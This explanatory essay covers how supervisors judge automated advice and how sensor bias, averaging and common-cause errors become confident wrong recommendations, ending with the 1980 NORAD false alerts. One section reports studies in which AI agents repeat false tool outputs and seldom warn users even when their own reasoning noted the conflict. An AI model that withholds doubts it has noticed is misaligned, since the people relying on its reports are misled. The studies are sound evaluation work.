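# How human supervisors judge automated advice, and how sensor errors become wrong recommendations

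## The supervisor, the computer and the advice

In supervisory control, a person directs and monitors a process through a computer that runs the control loop. The computer repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with a target and moves the valves or rudders. The person, called the supervisor, sets the targets and steps in when something goes wrong. Power stations, chemical plants and aircraft work this way. In many of them the computer also recommends what to do, and the supervisor must decide whether to follow the recommendation, often without seeing how the computer arrived at it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have studied this decision since the late 1970s.

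Suppose an operator is on the night shift at a chemical plant. The console is much like the one described in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (Moray, 1980), with banks of analogue and digital readings, lights that show whether subsystems are working normally, and screens that display the plant as a flow chart. A message appears with an instruction to shut down reactor 3 within two minutes because its core is overheating. It gives a core temperature of 230 °C, 20 degrees over the limit, but no explanation. The only temperature gauge the operator can read for that reactor shows 180 °C, which is normal. An unnecessary shutdown would lose a day's production, but someone could die if the reactor is failing and the operator leaves it running.

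Until the message appeared, the operator was doing what Moray calls a search task, scanning the readings and checking that each was within its tolerance. An abnormal state makes the supervisor an active controller again, and here that happens when the two minutes have already started.

### What counts as supervisory control

The standard definitions of supervisory control come from *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists that the US National Research Council held in 1983. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the motors, valves and other devices that act on the process). In the broad sense, the computer need only turn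 large amounts of data into a combined display, or turn a brief command into detailed actions, even if it gets no immediate feedback on those actions.

The two arrangements differ in how much the computer can do on its own. Under the strict definition, it responds to new information with only blanket authorization from the supervisor. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts only through the computer in both.

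The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize what happened for the manager. The analogy also shows the weak point, since a manager who knows the shop floor only from summaries will have trouble noticing when one is wrong.

Supervisors find it hard to do without summaries, though. Sheridan and Hennessy note that the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot follow everything that happens in it, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. Their ideal system would therefore present only the information needed for a decision, as clearly as possible, draw attention to failures, and suggest courses of action or at least show the probable results of each. Designers add advice partly because the supervisor cannot take everything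 in, but the same limit makes the advice hard to check in the time available.

### Two levels of computer and five jobs for the person

A supervisory system has at least two levels of computer. The upper one takes commands from the supervisor, assesses the situation and may give advice. The lower ones run particular tasks, such as holding the coolant flow in reactor 3 at its target. One supervisor with one upper computer can oversee many lower-level systems, which is much of the attraction, though it also puts the supervisor further from any single valve.

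The arrangement need not be elaborate. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button, which overrides the automatic closing. A simple relay operates the door. The chemical plant differs mainly in that its operator cannot see into the reactor.

The supervisor has five functions. *Planning* means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. *Instructing* means programming those plans into it. *Monitoring* means watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments to its targets. *Intervening* means breaking into the automatic loop to stop a task, deal with an emergency or allow a repair. *Learning* means using experience to plan better. Monitoring and adjusting feed back on each other almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and what the supervisor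 learns may not change the plans for a long time. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) draw these as three nested loops in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence.

In the most extreme cases, the plant would probably shut down reactor 3 by itself instead of sending the supervisor a message to intervene. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, nuclear plants of the early 1980s triggered their main safety systems automatically when conditions became extremely abnormal. The human supervisor took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures entirely. The reasoning at the time was that people coped far better than computers with non-routine situations, partly because engineers could not fully write down the equations and goals for them. This division leaves the person with the cases that are hardest to specify in advance, where a designer also has the least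 reason to be sure of the computer's advice.

### Where the decision aid sits

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a diagnosis or an action to a person who makes the final decision. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) placed the decision aid in a series of diagrams that add one element at a time.

Sheridan starts with a person connected to a process by displays and controls. He then adds an adviser that answers the person's questions but does not act on the process. The adviser can be a computer or another person, such as a coach who shouts instructions to an athlete. In a further diagram, he puts a computer between the person and the process, then splits it into the upper and lower levels described above. Finally, he divides the upper computer into a part that passes on commands and coordinates the lower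 computers, and a part that gives advice. He compares the first part to an organisation's production staff and the second to its research staff. Hawley and colleagues kept this division when they redrew the structure for air defence two decades later.

The first computer-based aids were used to diagnose illness, search for minerals and configure computer systems. Sheridan did not count these as supervisory control, and he noted that none of them involved decisions under time stress. By 1984, however, engineers were planning such aids for nuclear power plants and for handling gas-well blowouts, where people would have to use them under time stress with lives and capital at risk. A physician who doubts a computer's diagnosis can often order another test, but an operator with two minutes left probably has no time to check the computer's advice.

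### The true state and the measured values

Sheridan also gave separate symbols to three quantities that are easy to confuse. X is the true state of the process, which nobody can observe directly. Y is the set of measured values that reach the human operator, and Y′ is the set that reaches the decision aid. Y and Y′ can overlap, but each may contain measurements that the other lacks.

In the plant, X includes the actual temperature in the core of reactor 3, and Y includes the gauge reading of 180 °C. Y′ might include the same gauge reading together with readings from a pressure sensor and a coolant flow meter that do not appear on the operator's display. The figure of 230 °C is part of a state estimate, a description of the process that the computer calculates rather than measures. The computer adjusts a mathematical model of the reactor until some of its variables match the readings, then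 uses the model to calculate other variables that are difficult to measure directly. The operator uses a mental model, built from training and experience, to judge what a reading of 180 °C ought to mean.

The operator and the computer may disagree because they have different data, because they have the same data but different models of the reactor, or because a sensor has failed on either side. The operator may also misread an accurate instrument. Moray notes that glare, background noise and noise in the nervous system make reading an instrument a kind of statistical judgement. The operator cannot tell from the gap of 50 degrees which of these caused it.

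A precise answer from the computer doesn't settle it either. Sheridan defined the "knowledge" in a model as how much the model narrows down the possibilities, measured in bits. If a process has 16 possible states, a model that gives them all equal probability has 0 bits of knowledge. A model that puts all the probability on one state has log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and one that puts 1/2 on one state and 1/4 on each of two others has 2.5 bits. The measure depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, so a computer that picks the wrong state because a sensor has broken still scores the full 4 bits.

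Whether the model matches reality is a separate matter, which Sheridan called calibration. One of his measures for it is

C = Σ q log (q/p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each state, q is the reference probability, and the sum runs over all the states. (A high C means a bad match.) If the true state is known, q is 1 for that state and 0 for the rest, and C comes down to log (1/p) for the state that really holds. For the model with 2.5 bits of knowledge, C is 1 bit if the truth is its favourite state and 2 bits if the truth is one of the two runners-up. If the truth is any of the thirteen states that it ruled out, C is infinite. Sheridan thought this was as it should be: once a model has given a possibility zero probability, no later evidence can bring it back by the ordinary rules of probability. An operator who reads "230 °C" learns how specific the estimate is and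 nothing about its calibration.

### Four stages that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a task need not be entirely manual or entirely automatic.

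At the chemical plant, the first two stages are almost entirely automatic. Sensors collect the readings, and the computer uses them to estimate the plant's state. At the third stage, the computer recommends an action and the operator decides whether to accept it. If the operator agrees, the fourth stage is automatic again, because the lower-level computers close the valves. The operator therefore chooses the action, but bases that choice on information the machine has already gathered and analysed.

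Each stage can also have its own level of automation. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-point scale from Sheridan's work, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. The middle levels involve advice. At level 4 the computer suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.

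The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens to reactor 3 if the operator is still undecided when the two minutes run out. The reactor keeps running at level 5 but shuts down at level 6. The Patriot air defence missile system has a mode of each kind. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that an operator must approve a launch in the semi-automatic mode, while in the automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. The operator can prevent a launch in both modes, but in the automatic mode the launch goes ahead if the operator is still undecided when the time runs out.

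Parasuraman and colleagues, as summarised by Hawley and colleagues, argue that how much a designer should automate depends on how reliable the automation is, what happens when it fails, and how it affects the operator, who may become overloaded, lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much or lose the skill to take over. They would accept a system that performs somewhat worse on paper to keep the person actively involved.

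### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

The same arrangement is now used outside control rooms. AI software marks a suspected tumour on a scan for a radiologist, calculates a defendant's risk of reoffending for a judge, or writes a change to a program for an engineer to approve. The scan, the criminal record and the existing code take the place of the sensors, and a person still has to accept or reject the result.

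In all these settings, the advice can be right or wrong, and the person can accept or reject it. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) bases a probability analysis on this division. For reactor 3, the division gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right: the core is overheating** | The reactor shuts down in time | Under-reliance: the reactor keeps running and overheats |
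| **Advice is wrong: the core is normal** | Over-reliance: a needless shutdown | The reactor rightly keeps running |

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Which is more dangerous depends on the advice. Here over-reliance loses a day's production, while under-reliance could kill people. If the computer had instead recommended keeping an overheating reactor running, over-reliance would have been the deadly mistake.

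Rejecting wrong advice does not always lead to the right action. If the only options are to shut down or carry on, an operator who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. But if the operator can also cut the feed to the reactor or switch to a backup pump, they still have to choose among the other options. Lehner and colleagues assume that a person who rejects advice must then solve the problem alone in the remaining time, and will do so less accurately than someone who had the full time.

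How often supervisors accept advice is a poor measure of how well they judge it. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment in which 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to one another, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. Someone who always accepted the aid's advice would never under-rely on it, but would also follow all of its mistakes. Doing better requires discrimination, the ability to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice.

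Sheridan and Hennessy stress that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator who distrusts a sound system may spend a lot of time checking its low-level functions. Operators can also trust a computer too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work by Wood from 1982 in which relative novices could either do a task themselves or hand it to a computer algorithm. Some chose the algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

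## How a sensor error becomes a wrong recommendation

The message about reactor 3 was the result of four steps. Sensors took measurements, and the computer turned them into a state estimate, found a diagnosis to explain it, and chose an action to recommend. Each step relies mainly on the previous step's output and passes on less information than it received. A sensor error can therefore reach the operator as a clear instruction, with nothing to show where it came from.

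As a simpler case, suppose a storage tank at the same plant is at 96 °C, and the computer recommends a shutdown when the temperature goes above 100 °C. The tank's sensor is noisy, so its readings scatter at random with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. It also has a sensor bias of +5 degrees, a constant error that raises every reading. That is about 5 percent of the true value, towards the low end of the range in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which cites biases of 1.2 to 60 percent of the nominal value from the aerospace literature.

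| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement** | The true temperature, 96 °C | Readings scattered around 101 °C | How much of each reading is temperature, bias or noise |
| **State estimate** | Sixteen readings | 101 °C, with a standard error of 0.5 degrees | The separate readings, and any doubt about the sensor itself |
| **Diagnosis** | The estimate, and how often each fault occurs | "Cooling fault" | The other explanations and their probabilities |
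| **Recommendation** | The diagnosis, and the costs of acting or waiting | "Shut down" | How close the decision was |

### Measurement

A high reading can mean that the process has changed, that the instrument is faulty, or that something altered the number on its way to the software. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, puts all of these in one equation:

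y = D(h(x) + b + n).

Here y is the number that the software receives and x is the true quantity. The function h describes how the instrument responds to x, b is the bias, n is the noise, and D covers any change to the number between the instrument and the software. For the tank, h and D change nothing, so y = 96 + 5 + n. The software receives only the total, so a reading of 101 looks the same whether the tank is at 101 °C with an unbiased sensor or at 96 °C with a biased one.

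Errors in D are easy to overlook. Klymenko's companion paper, *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026), describes defects in Eclipse Milo, an open-source package that carries readings between industrial machines and other software. The package converted or subtracted some 64-bit whole numbers incorrectly, which changed readings from properly working instruments, so a technician who tested the sensor would have found no fault.

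### The state estimate

Readings from the tank's biased sensor are normally distributed around 101 °C, so the 100 °C limit is half a standard deviation below the mean, and a single reading exceeds it with probability 0.69. Without the bias, the mean would be 96 °C, the limit would be two standard deviations above it, and a reading would exceed the limit with probability 0.02.

An engineer who sees the readings jump around might have the computer average 16 of them. If the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others, the random errors partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average, called its standard error, falls to

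2 / √16 = 0.5 degrees.

Averaging the 16 readings doesn't remove the bias, because the bias is the same in all of them. The average still centres on 101, which is now two standard errors above the limit, so it exceeds the limit with probability 0.98. With an unbiased sensor, the limit would be eight standard errors above the centre, and a false shutdown would almost never happen.

Averaging has also made the wrong answer look more certain, because the computer reports a standard error of 0.5 degrees instead of 2. The typical error, counting both bias and noise, is √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 degrees for one reading and √(5² + 0.5²) = 5.0 degrees for the average. So averaging has cut the reported uncertainty by three-quarters but the typical error by only about 7 percent. If the computer draws a 95 percent interval around its estimate, the interval from a single reading contains the true temperature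 only 29 percent of the time, and the interval from the average practically never does.

Control systems often average readings continuously with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next reading, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading that arrives. The standard version calculates the uncertainty of its estimate from the amount of noise the engineer told it to expect and how fast the process can change, but not from the readings. With the settings of Klymenko's filter, the stated uncertainty settles at about a fifth of the sensor noise. For the tank, that is 0.4 degrees, whether the sensor is accurate, 5 degrees off or 50 degrees off.

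Plants often calculate quality, concentration or yield from other variables instead of measuring them directly, using a model called a soft sensor. Engineers validate the model before they use it, but *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) points out that its estimates can gradually diverge from the real process after a sensor drifts, the raw material changes or someone services the equipment. The biased estimates can then affect control, alarms and production schedules.

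### The diagnosis

An estimate above the limit sets off an alarm, and the computer has to work out what the alarm means. That depends partly on how common the fault is. Suppose that the tank has a cooling fault 1 percent of the time. A sensor raises an alarm in 95 percent of checks when there is a fault, and in 2 percent of checks when there is none. (An unbiased sensor on the tank at 96 °C has about that false alarm rate.)

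It is tempting to conclude that an alarm means a 95 percent chance of a fault. The right figure comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a fault are the probability that there is one divided by the probability that there isn't. Bayes' rule then becomes

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm if fault) / P(alarm if no fault).

The ratio on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, and the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99. The odds afterwards are 47.5 / 99 = 0.48, which is a probability of 0.48 / 1.48, or 32 percent.

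Counting cases gives the same result. In 10,000 checks, 100 involve a fault, and 95 of those produce an alarm. The other 9,900 checks produce 198 false alarms. Only 95 of the 293 alarms are real, because so few checks involve a fault.

The chance that an alarm from the same sensor is correct would be very different in plants where the fault is more or less common. If the fault were present 10 percent of the time, one alarm would mean an 84 percent chance of a fault, but if it were present 0.1 percent of the time, the chance would be less than 5 percent. A supervisor who knows only the sensor's accuracy can't tell which of these chances applies.

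The calculation also assumes that the 2 percent false alarm rate is correct. For the biased sensor, the real rate at 96 °C is 69 percent. Even if that sensor detected every fault, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.69 = 1.45, and an alarm would raise the probability of a fault from 1 percent to about 1.4 percent. The computer would still calculate 32 percent, because it uses the figures from the sensor's specification.

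A computer can avoid this mistake only if its model includes a biased sensor as a possible explanation. If the designers included only a cooling fault and normal operation, the computer will count every high reading as evidence of a cooling fault. A biased sensor then has zero probability in the model, and by Sheridan's argument no number of further readings can change that.

### Two alarms with one cause

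A second sensor could help settle whether an alarm is correct if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. Each alarm then multiplies the odds by 47.5, so two alarms give odds of 47.5 × 47.5 / 99 = 22.8, a probability of 96 percent.

Now suppose that both alarms depend on one temperature probe, which feeds two displays. Whenever one alarm sounds, rightly or wrongly, so does the other. An error in the probe is therefore a common-cause error, a single error that makes several apparently separate sources wrong together. Once the first alarm has sounded, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability of a fault stays at 32 percent. A computer that treats the alarms as independent will report 96 percent.

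Even partial dependence between sensors can make two alarms much weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose the two sensors are separate, each still with a false alarm rate of 2 percent, but a shared electrical problem sets off both in 0.5 percent of normal checks. The shared problem causes only a quarter of each sensor's false alarms, but nearly all the cases in which both sensors give a false alarm together. Two alarms together then mean a 64 percent chance of a fault.

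*LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (2026) warns that two variables can agree because they share an instrument, a formula, a soft sensor or a control action. These links can be hard to find in a large plant. The two variables will be closely correlated in the plant's records, so each will look like a good check on the other.

Fusion, the combining of several data sources into one estimate, can create the same problem later in the process. *Detection Systems Information Fusion* (Bath, Boswell and colleagues, 2005) describes a US Navy system called the Cooperative Engagement Capability. Ships and aircraft send one another their radar measurements, and each runs the same Kalman filter on the same data, so every ship has a nearly identical picture of the airspace. The system can keep following an aircraft when one radar loses it, and measurements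 from several angles reduce errors in its estimated position. But if three crews see the same aircraft at the same place on their screens, their agreement is not evidence that the position is right, because each screen shows a copy of the same estimate.

### The recommendation

The last step turns a number into an action, usually with a cut-off. An estimate of 99.9 °C leaves the tank running and an estimate of 100.1 °C shuts it down, although the difference is much smaller than the noise in a single reading. If the tank were at 80 °C, the bias of +5 degrees would make no difference to the recommendation. It matters when the true temperature is between 95 and 100 °C, where it moves the estimate across the limit. (A bias of −5 degrees would be worse, since it would hide true temperatures between 100 and 105 °C.)

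A more careful system might put the cut-off on the probability of a fault and set it according to the costs. If a needless shutdown costs A and a missed fault costs B, shutting down is the cheaper choice on average whenever the probability of a fault is above

A / (A + B).

If a missed fault is nine times as bad as a needless shutdown, the computer should recommend a shutdown whenever the probability of a fault is above 10 percent. It should therefore recommend one after a single alarm, when the probability is 32 percent, and after two independent alarms, when it is 96 percent. In both cases the operator sees only "shut down", not the probability. The advice after a single alarm is sensible, even though about two times in three there is no fault. An operator who then finds the tank working normally could easily conclude that the computer is unreliable.

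A written explanation does not necessarily bring the doubt back. In the companion paper, Klymenko had four small language models explain 260 diagnoses from an automatic fault detector, 26 of which were wrong. Klymenko instructed the models to state the detector's diagnosis and used automatic checks to reject any explanation that named a different cause. Every accepted explanation of a wrong diagnosis therefore repeated the mistake in fluent sentences. There was good reason for this rule, because when the models chose the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in only 47 to 59 percent of cases, while the detector was right in 90 percent.

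A wrong action does not always lead to a bad result. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 20 zones for 30 days, with a controller that increases ventilation when the carbon dioxide in a room reaches 1,000 parts per million. Every 15 minutes, the simulation compared the choice this controller made from faulty sensor readings with the choice an ideal controller made from the true values. The choices differed 1.2 percent of the time when the sensors did not drift and 7.0 percent of the time when they drifted at eight times the normal rate, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

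The errors did little harm because the controller increased ventilation needlessly about as often as it failed to increase it when needed, and because carbon dioxide builds up slowly. Smoothing the readings by taking the median of the last three raised the controller's disagreement with the ideal controller from 2.6 to 6.3 percent, because the smoothed value lagged behind the true one near the limit.

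These results probably don't apply to the tank. The simulated drift moved up and down, and Saad Saoud notes that a persistent bias could do more damage by pushing readings across the limit in the same direction each time. Stopping a plant is also much harder to undo than 15 minutes of extra ventilation.

### Range checks, voting and predictions

Engineers have several ways to catch a bad reading before it affects a recommendation. The simplest is a range check, which rejects missing values and values that the process can't produce, such as a tank temperature of −40 °C. Similar checks look for sensors stuck at one value. These checks work well on obvious faults. Klymenko tested a set of them on a simulated tank and a simulated heated vessel, using 2,942 faults and process changes of 13 kinds. When the checks detected a stuck, saturated, missing or out-of-range value, they identified the cause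 correctly at least 99 percent of the time. But a range check would accept a false reading of 101 °C from a tank with a limit of 100 °C, because the tank could actually reach that temperature.

Checking how fast the reading changes can do better. If the tank can't warm faster than a certain rate, a faster jump in the reading must come from the sensor or the data path. In Klymenko's tests, removing this check reduced the share of sudden biases that the system correctly attributed to the sensor from 99 percent to zero. But the check needs a large jump to work. When the bias was twice the noise, the system attributed it to the sensor in 24 percent of cases for the tank and 12 percent for the vessel. At four times the noise, the figures were 89 and 79 percent, and from five times they were at least 97 percent. The +5 degree bias in the worked example is 2.5 times the noise, which is in the range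 where the check usually fails. The check also can't detect a bias that the sensor has had since installation, because there is no jump in the reading.

This weakness has a mathematical cause. Klymenko proves that a real change and a sensor bias of the same size and timing produce readings with exactly the same probability distribution. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at those implied by the base rates of process changes and sensor faults, however many readings the computer collects. Only information from outside those readings can distinguish the two, such as a limit on how fast the process can change or a measurement of another quantity.

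Voting uses several sensors to measure the same quantity. With three sensors, the computer can take the middle value, so that one bad sensor can't determine the result. Suppose each sensor has an independent 1 percent chance of reading falsely high. The chance that at least two do so is about 0.03 percent. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance of an error that affects all three, perhaps because a technician calibrated them against the same faulty instrument, the chance of a wrong result rises to about 0.13 percent. More than three-quarters of that comes from the shared error, so adding a fourth and fifth sensor of the same kind would hardly help. Voting can also miss slow drift if sensors of the same make and age drift in the same direction.

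The computer can compare a sensor's reading with a model's prediction, instead of with other sensors, and raise an alarm when the gap is too large. But the prediction often depends on past readings from the same sensor. Klymenko's Kalman filter moves its estimate about 4 percent of the way towards each new reading. Suppose the tank's sensor starts to drift by 0.04 degrees per reading, the slowest rate in the tests for a sensor with this much noise. After 300 readings it is 12 degrees off, but the filter's estimate has moved most of the way with it, so the gap between prediction and reading never averages more than about 0.9 degrees. One of the alarm tests adds up only gaps larger than about half the noise, or 1 degree for this sensor, so the average gap is slightly too small to count.

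Most of the simulated drifts were faster and set off an alarm, but the system usually gave the wrong cause. Of 207 drifts that it detected from a single set of readings, it reported a sensor fault for 2 and a change in the process for 176. In those 176 cases, an operator would have seen a message that the plant was changing when only the sensor had drifted.

Klymenko solved most of this problem by adding a second signal that measured how fast the process was changing and was not affected by the sensor faults. The system then correctly identified the sensor as the cause of 198 of 213 detected drifts, and the share of all detected events attributed to the right cause rose from 91.2 to 99.0 percent. This works only if the second signal is separate from the first. The method in *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* is designed to ensure this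 by using the plant's documents to choose which measurements can be used to check which others. On real test data, the method reduced the average prediction error by 30.7 percent.

The checks also did worse on real signals, which are messier than simulated ones. When Klymenko added faults to recordings from a water-circulation rig, with only one set of readings for each quantity, the share of events detected fell from 96.3 to 80.8 percent, and the share of detected events attributed to the right cause fell to 84.5 percent. False alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 per hour, and reached 46 per hour on other recordings from the same rig. At that rate, most alarms would be false and the checks would be a serious nuisance to an operator.

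### False inputs in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that calls other programs, known as tools, to do tasks such as searching the web or running calculations. The tools' outputs serve as its sensor readings, and the agent combines them into an answer. Researchers can change a tool's output and check whether the error reaches the answer, which is much harder to do in a working plant.

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer factual questions with a search engine, summarise documents with help from a second language model, and solve arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers replaced the key information in each tool's result with something false but plausible. For example, they changed search results to give a former German chancellor as the current one. In the arithmetic problems, they multiplied or divided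 the correct result by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half the cases.

The table shows how often the false information appeared in the final answer. The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | All questions | Questions the model got right on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Web search** | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| **Second language model** | 40.1% | 26.8% |
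| **Running code** | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Many of the 14 models were small or a few generations old. Yang and colleagues also gave part of the search test to four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and the four repeated the false information about half the time.

Like a range check, the models were better at rejecting values that didn't fit. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the share of false answers fell from 68.0 to 12.6 percent. Models also accepted the wrong result of a calculation more often if it had the right sign.

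Errors built up when a task needed more than one tool. Six models had to find a fact and then use it in a calculation. They got more than 98 percent of these tasks right when both tools returned correct results, and between 19.8 and 26.2 percent when both results were false. In one pair of tools, the models accepted the false result 49.1 percent of the time at one step and 55.0 percent at the other. If the steps were independent, the models would reject both false results in 0.509 × 0.450, or about 23 percent, of tasks, which is roughly consistent with the accuracy observed.

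Doubt that is missing from a model's answer often appears in its reasoning. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two models when they had given a false calculation as their answer. The models noted a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of these cases, and their reasoning contained the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Yet across all the models, only 4.2 percent of the answers that repeated false search results or calculations included a warning to the user. A supervisor who saw only the answers would rarely have seen a sign that something was wrong.

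In one comparison, six models accepted 40.2 percent of false calculations when these came from a tool, but only 1.8 percent when the same output came in the user's message. The tasks also differed in other ways, since a model with no tool has to do its own arithmetic. Still, a test in which people show a model a wrong number could badly underestimate how often it will accept one from a tool.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents notice that something has gone wrong. Six models carried out 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool failed once, returning either an error message or a believable wrong value, such as a number that was 20 to 60 percent off. In their messages, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of trials with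 a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials where nothing was wrong, so their ability to spot wrong values was weaker than the 58.8 percent figure suggests.

The wrong values had little measurable effect on what the agents finally did. The files, bookings and other records matched those from a fault-free trial 60.4 percent of the time. Two fault-free trials matched each other 63.3 percent of the time, so the difference was within normal variation. This resembles the ventilation results, but Kraishan points out that a value an agent only reads may change what it tells the user without changing any record. A person relying on the agent's report would then still receive the error.

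Asking models to be more careful has had mixed results. Kraishan told two of the models to check after every step whether the result was what they expected, but this made no clear difference to how often they noticed a fault. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced the share of false calculations the models accepted from 40.2 to 30.4 percent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports more success with a second language model that checked the agent's work against the tools' actual output. In that study, 6 to 26 percent of trials with a fault ended in a confident invented answer, typically because the agent had accepted the bad data when it first appeared.

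*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports the experiment closest to control-room conditions. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. Each model first worked alone from a summary of the plant's measurements, then received the same summary with a diagnosis from a specialised statistical program, which was sometimes wrong. The models were right 64.7 percent of the time on their own and 77.4 percent with the program's diagnosis. The program alone was right 83.3 percent of the time, so adding a language model made the final diagnosis less accurate.

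The models passed on some of the program's errors. In 99 cases, the model had been right on its own and the program was wrong, and the model switched to a wrong answer in 15 of them. In 14 of those 15, the plant was running normally and the model copied the program's false alarm. Far more often, the models failed to correct their own mistakes when the program was right. In 295 cases, the program was right and the model had been wrong, and the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them.

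Kim then told the models to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better and not to defer automatically to either source. The models lost 6 right answers, down from 15, but missed 161 corrections, up from 140. When they also saw their own earlier diagnosis, they lost no right answers but missed 215 corrections. The instructions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and overall accuracy did not improve.

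## Three failures traced from the data to the decision

Klymenko, and Yang and colleagues, planted the errors they studied, so they knew from the start which data were wrong. After a real failure, investigators have to work backwards from the outcome, using recordings, wreckage and interviews. Official reports on three failures give enough detail to follow an error from the equipment to the people in charge: the false warnings of a missile attack on the United States in June 1980, the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and the shooting down of a British Tornado jet by an American Patriot battery in 2003. The people in charge caught the error within minutes in 1980, but they did not in the other two cases, and 230 people died.

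### The false missile warnings of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers, falsely showed that submarines had launched two missiles towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more false launches. The duty controller ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

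US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the incident and described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A satellite might register a natural source of heat as a launch, but that source would not produce a missile's track on radar.

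The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), in a bunker under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, analysed the sensor data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and a backup site. The satellites and one radar system also sent their data straight to all four posts. An officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore see a submarine attack on two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD.

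The fault was in the messages from NORAD. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A chip in the device that assembled these messages failed and began replacing some zeros with 2s at random. The sensors and NORAD's analysis were correct, and the error came in after the last calculation. NORAD's staff couldn't see it because they had no display of what they were sending. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, attributes the false alerts partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. A simple range check would not have been enough, since a real attack could involve two missiles or 22.

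Staff at Strategic Air Command called NORAD, where nobody saw any missiles. The display cleared, and the bomber crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Then the display showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union, and a little later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines. Within minutes of the first warning, all the command posts had concluded that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they concluded this because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the numbers differed between command posts.

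The posts disagreed partly by luck. If the chip had put the same 2s in the same places in every message, the displays would have agreed, and a common-cause error would have looked like confirmation. The data straight from the sensors would still have revealed the error.

The officers had little time, because a missile from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes and one from a submarine sooner. Bombers still on the ground when it landed would be lost, so the controller had the engines started before anyone had finished checking. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent. Starting the engines does very little harm compared with losing the bombers, so the cut-off A / (A + B) is low, and starting them makes sense even when an attack is very unlikely.

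Some of the reaction continued after the check had succeeded. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a conference of senior officers, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standard procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

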